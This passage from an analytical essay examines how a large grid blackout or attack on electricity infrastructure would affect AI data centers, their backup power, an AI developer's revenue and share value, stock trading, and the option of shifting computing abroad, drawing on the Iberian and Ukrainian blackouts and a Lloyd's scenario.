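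Such a plant would keep a data center running through most blackouts without tanker trucks. But generating one gigawatt takes roughly 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, far too much to store at the site, so the plant depends on a pipeline. Many of the compressors that move the gas burn gas from the pipeline, but others run on electricity, as do many of the wells and processing plants that supply pipelines. In February 2021, Texas utilities cut power to some gas facilities during a winter storm, which reduced the fuel reaching power plants and made the electricity shortage worse. An attacker could also attack the pipeline directly.

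Many on-site plants normally run in sync with the public grid and can't run alone without extra controls to keep their voltage steady. A site with its own plant also needs spare turbines, since it can't draw power from a neighboring plant when a turbine fails.

Many data centers cool their machines by evaporating water. Google has said its average data center uses about 450,000 gallons a day. The water usually comes from a public supply that relies on electric pumps. Newer AI sites often recirculate the same water and need much less.

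The links to customers are the remaining weak point, and a data center with perfect backup power can still lose most of its local customers within hours. In the Iberian blackout, the main routers and data centers kept working, according to the Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out*, but traffic fell to the level of a normal night because so many people couldn't get online. Mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four, according to Beck Peccoz.

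### Why a large transformer takes years to replace

Whether a blackout lasts days or months depends largely on what the attackers break. The hardest parts to replace are large transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it at the other end. The biggest weigh several hundred tons, and moving one can require a special rail car. Manufacturers build each one to order, a limited number of factories can make them, and the United States imports most of its supply. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, reported waits of 80 to 210 weeks. Data center developers are in the same queue because they need transformers for new sites.

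Utilities keep some spare transformers and have agreements to share them. In a 2012 test, the Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved three emergency transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them working in under six days. The following year, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The utility rerouted power, avoided a major blackout and repaired the substation in 27 days. Spares and rerouting can make up for a few losses, but an attack on dozens of sites could leave too few spares and too few working routes.

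Computer attacks have so far caused only short blackouts. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within six hours, partly by operating switches by hand. A second attack a year later cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. To keep the power off for months, attackers would have to destroy equipment or keep attacking. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 that such destruction is possible in principle by wrecking a diesel generator with commands sent to its controls, but nobody has done this to a national grid.

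### Who gets power first

Engineers restart a dead grid in stages. They begin with plants that can start without outside electricity, use those to start others, and restore power early to nuclear plants' safety systems. Hospitals, emergency services, and water and gas facilities usually come before ordinary businesses. A 100-megawatt data center uses as much electricity as about 80,000 American homes, so officials would find it hard to justify reconnecting one while homes still had no power.

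American authorities have already treated data centers' backup generators as a reserve for power shortages. On June 30, 2026, before a heat wave, the Department of Energy let the grid operator PJM direct data centers and other large users to run their backup generators. PJM's request covered sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). On July 3 the department extended the authority to July 7. The department's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026) describes this as a last resort, for use just before or during power cuts to ordinary customers. It exempts generators at places such as hospitals, 911 call centers, waterworks and gas pipelines.

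The US Energy Department let PJM decide whether data centers had to use their backup generators during the heatwave. PJM came close to using that authority on the evening of July 2 but didn't. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) incorrectly presented the department's order as an instruction to the data centers.

The department issued another such order for October 13 to 16 (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, The National). The weather was only unseasonably warm, and PJM expected demand of about 113,000 megawatts, two-thirds of July's record. But plants totaling 61,000 megawatts of capacity were out of service, mostly for planned work. The order was the ninth that year to let PJM call on large users' generators, and Souder writes that PJM had never used the authority. The Department of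 Energy estimates in *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, over three times what PJM's data centers draw.

These orders are meant for shortages of a few hours or days. If an attack followed such an order, some data centers would start the blackout with partly empty fuel tanks. A site that started with 48 hours of fuel and ran its generators for 10 hours a day for two days would have 28 hours left.

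Texas has put similar powers into permanent law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, require large users with enough backup generation to run it or reduce their demand in an emergency. The rules apply to new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts. Large users that connect after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when it is cutting off other customers. The law exempts critical industrial users and gas facilities, but not AI.

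In July 2026 the Texas utility commission applied the law to a planned 260-megawatt AI data center beside a wind farm, on the same site as the gas turbines. White & Case reports that the data center must disconnect from the grid within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation. The developer objected that shutting down that quickly damages servers and can destroy data. The commission treated this as a business risk the developer had accepted in return for a faster connection. A data center with its own generators could keep working after disconnecting, but one without them would lose its revenue until the emergency ended.

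### When data centers leave the grid together

Backup power protects a data center but can make the grid less stable. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Data centers using a total of about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power. Many had controls that typically disconnect them from the grid after three dips in a minute and keep them off until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of that demand stayed off the grid for hours, according to NERC.

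A sudden drop in demand is dangerous because power plants briefly produce more power than customers use, which raises voltage and frequency. The 2024 drop was small enough for operators to correct easily. A larger one came on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another Virginia line out of service and data centers using 2,970 megawatts disconnected. This raised the voltage further, which caused a second group to disconnect. PJM put the total drop at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of its demand at the time, and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

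Both events are good evidence that backup systems work for short periods. They also suggest that an attacker could do more damage than expected by tripping a few lines, because thousands of megawatts of data centers could disconnect from the grid at once. Shalin Savalia, an engineer at AWS, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that companies copied the same cautious designs from site to site, so the sites all react together. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit the first binding rules for data centers by the end of 2026, but PJM doesn't expect data centers to be required to stay connected through brief voltage dips until 2027.

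### Spain and Portugal: a whole grid for a day

The Iberian blackout is the best recent example of a complete collapse. In about 90 seconds, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, which was all the electricity their mainlands were using (Digital Substation, 2026). The cause was a failure to control voltage, with no sign of an attack. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, calls it the first event of its kind. Nearly 60 million people lost power, and the last of them got it back after around 17 hours (UKERC, *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, 2026).

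Card payments failed immediately. CaixaBank Research estimates from payment data that online spending in Spain fell by about 54% that day. It also fell in parts of the country that still had power, probably because the servers were on the mainland. People made up almost half of the lost purchases over the next two days, which reduced the net loss to 28% of a normal day's spending.

An AI developer might recover less of its lost sales than a shop would. Someone who couldn't buy shoes on Monday can buy them on Tuesday, but a customer that pays by usage won't necessarily use the model twice as much the next day. Either way, one day's loss is tiny. Spain's engineers could also draw power from France and Morocco to restart the grid, and nothing had destroyed their equipment.

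### Ukraine: partial power for years

Russia began its large-scale missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's grid in October 2022. On November 23, a barrage disconnected all the nuclear plants Ukraine still controlled, and most of the country lost power. Engineers restored much of the supply within a day or so. The International Energy Agency estimated that by September 2024, Ukraine had lost more than two-thirds of its prewar generating capacity to destruction, damage or occupation.

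Ukraine mostly avoided a total blackout by rationing. Grid operators switched districts off in turn, often for many hours a day, while businesses bought generators and neighboring countries supplied electricity. The economy shrank by almost 30% in 2022, the year of the invasion, but grew by 2.9% in 2024 despite the power cuts. Exports of computer services rose slightly in 2022, since programmers need little electricity and could work from places with generators or satellite internet.

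Ukraine's experience is strong evidence against assuming that repeated attacks on a grid will stop an economy for months. It is less reassuring for AI developers, because an AI data center can use as much electricity as a city, while a programmer's laptop uses a few dozen watts. A country that rations electricity for two years could have open shops, working banks and growing output while its largest data centers remain disconnected. Ukraine also had allies who sent equipment and power, and an air defense that stopped many attacks, which another country might lack.

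### The Business Blackout scenario

In 2015 Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published *Business Blackout*, a scenario of a cyberattack on the northeastern United States. In the scenario, malicious software spreads undetected through power plants' control rooms. When the attackers activate it, 50 generators overload and burn out. The resulting blackout covers 15 states and Washington, D.C., and leaves 93 million people without power. Power returns to some areas within 24 hours but takes weeks to reach others.

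The study puts the loss to the American economy at $243 billion over five years, or a little over 1% of one year's output at the time. In an extreme version with 100 damaged generators, the loss exceeds $1 trillion, nearly 6% of a year's output. Insurers would pay $21.4 billion in the main version:

| Who makes the claim | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| Companies that lost power | $10.5 billion |
| Owners of power plants | $4.5 billion |
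| Companies elsewhere that relied on those without power | $3.7 billion |
| Companies that others sue over the attack | $2.3 billion |
| Households and event organizers | $0.5 billion |

*The figures add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding.*

Insurance would cover only about 9% of the economic loss, and nearly half of the claims would come from companies affected only by the loss of electricity. An AI developer with offices or rented computing in the region could be one of them.

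Lloyd's considered the scenario improbable but technically possible. The scenario's main loss estimate is smaller, relative to the economy, than the US loss during COVID-19, when technology shares rose. But people in 2020 had electricity, so they could replace shops and offices with software. The scenario also predates the AI boom. The area around Washington now has the world's largest cluster of data centers, so the same blackout would do more harm to the computing industry today.

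In 2023, Lloyd's estimated that a cyberattack on a major payments system could cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, with a range of $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on severity. In 2025, it estimated that an extreme solar storm, which can overload transformers in several countries at once, could cost the world $2.4 trillion, with a range of $1.2 trillion to $9.1 trillion. Neither scenario describes AI misuse, but a grid attack could also stop payments or damage equipment that takes years to replace, which would increase the losses.

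A national blackout would require a broader attack than the one in *Business Blackout*. In 2014 The Wall Street Journal reported a federal analysis that found that knocking out nine important substations on a hot day could black out the country from coast to coast, possibly for weeks or months. Ukraine's experience suggests that engineers would restore some supply much sooner, though they might do so by leaving large users disconnected.

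### What the lost revenue is worth

Lost sales alone would barely matter to shareholders, even in a very long blackout. The table uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and its $1.1 trillion value at the listing. The percentages of revenue lost are assumptions.

| Blackout | Revenue lost while it lasts | Total | Share of company value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region, 5 days | 10% | $92 million | 0.01% |
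| Several states, 3 weeks | 30% | $1.2 billion | 0.1% |
| National, 6 weeks | 80% | $6.2 billion | 0.6% |
| National, 1 year | 80% | $54 billion | 5% |

Anthropic could also survive the cash drain. If its costs doubled from the third quarter's level and it lost 80% of its revenue for a year, it would use up about $127 billion of the roughly $210 billion it had after the listing. It would use less if its contracts excused it from some of its fixed commitments.

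The share price would fall a lot only if the damage outlasted the blackout. Nearly all customers would survive five days without power and want the same software afterward, but after six weeks many small businesses would have failed, and others would have lost their stock, staff or customers. New data centers would open late because utilities would use the available transformers for homes and hospitals. Investors would probably also demand a higher return from any business that needs a gigawatt of reliable power.

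Suppose a blackout wipes out next year's profit at the hypothetical $200 billion company from the first section, permanently reduces its later profits by 20%, and raises its discount rate from 10% to 11%. Together, these effects would cut the company's value by 37%, to $126 billion. If its profits all lay ten years further away, as a young developer's might, it would lose 39%.

With an L of 37%, the filter from the earlier example would benefit a risk-neutral employee if it lowered the chance of such a blackout by more than 2.7 percentage points. After a regional blackout of a few days, L would probably be below 1%, too low for the filter to be worth its cost. The 37% figure depends on two guesses, the 20% and the one-point increase. The loss could be much smaller if the government restored data centers early or if customers rushed to buy AI tools for defending the grid. Debt or a second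 attack could make it larger.

### Payments and the stock exchange

Customers who have money may still be unable to pay during a blackout, because card terminals need power and a network connection, and businesses can't approve invoices while their accounting systems are down. An AI developer can collect the money later if the blackout is short. If it is long, the developer may have to choose between providing free computing to customers who might go bankrupt and cutting off customers who would have stayed for years.

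A regional blackout could also stop shareholders from selling, but probably not for long. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, and the New York Stock Exchange both run their main trading computers in New Jersey, most of which depends on PJM's grid. Both exchanges have generators and backup sites near Chicago, and American rules require large exchanges to be able to resume trading by the next business day after a widespread disruption. The Madrid exchange kept trading through the Iberian blackout on backup power.

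A stock exchange needs brokers, banks and staff who can do their jobs. Hurricane Sandy closed the American stock market for two days in 2012, largely because traders couldn't travel safely. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the market stayed shut for four trading days, and the S&P 500 lost 11.6% in the first week after it reopened. In a national blackout, an exchange's backup site would lose grid power along with its main one, and regulators might keep the market closed so that people without internet access weren't at a disadvantage.

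An employee who had $4 million of shares ready to sell on the day of the attack would have to wait for the market to reopen and sell at whatever the price was then. If the price had fallen by 37%, the shares would bring in $2.5 million. The delay would matter most to someone who had borrowed against the shares or needed cash to get their family out of the affected area. Someone still in a lock-up couldn't have sold anyway, so the closure would affect them only if it outlasted the lock-up.

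### Moving the work abroad

AI companies may not depend on any one country's grid, because they can send customers' requests to data centers overseas, and users will hardly notice an extra tenth of a second. This works well when a blackout is regional, because the blackout cuts off customers as well as computers. Suppose a developer normally uses 85% of its capacity, and a blackout hits an area with 20% of its computers and 20% of its demand. If it started with 100 units of computing, it has 80 left, which is enough for the 68 that its remaining customers want [0.8 × 85].

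A blackout of the whole United States would be different, because so much of the world's AI computing is there. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated the American share of the largest AI computing clusters at about 75%, with another 15% in China. If the same developer had 75% of its capacity in the United States and 40% of its demand abroad, it would have 25 units left for foreign customers who wanted 34. It could meet about three-quarters of that foreign demand, or 29% of its original total demand. American customers with generators and satellite links would compete for the remaining machines, as would the American government.

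Rivals would also be trying to rent overseas capacity, so a developer could count only on what it had already reserved. It would also need copies of its models, customer data and login systems already in place overseas. After the Iranian strikes in the Gulf, some AWS customers permanently lost data because they had no copy elsewhere. Ukraine's largest bank, PrivatBank, moved its systems to foreign data centers in about 45 days after the invasion, but its own machines still had power during the move. Some customers' contracts or national laws also forbid moving data across borders.

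Companies that own data centers abroad, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, would be best placed to profit from a national blackout. A developer that mostly rents capacity would have to pay whatever they charged or let a competitor take it.
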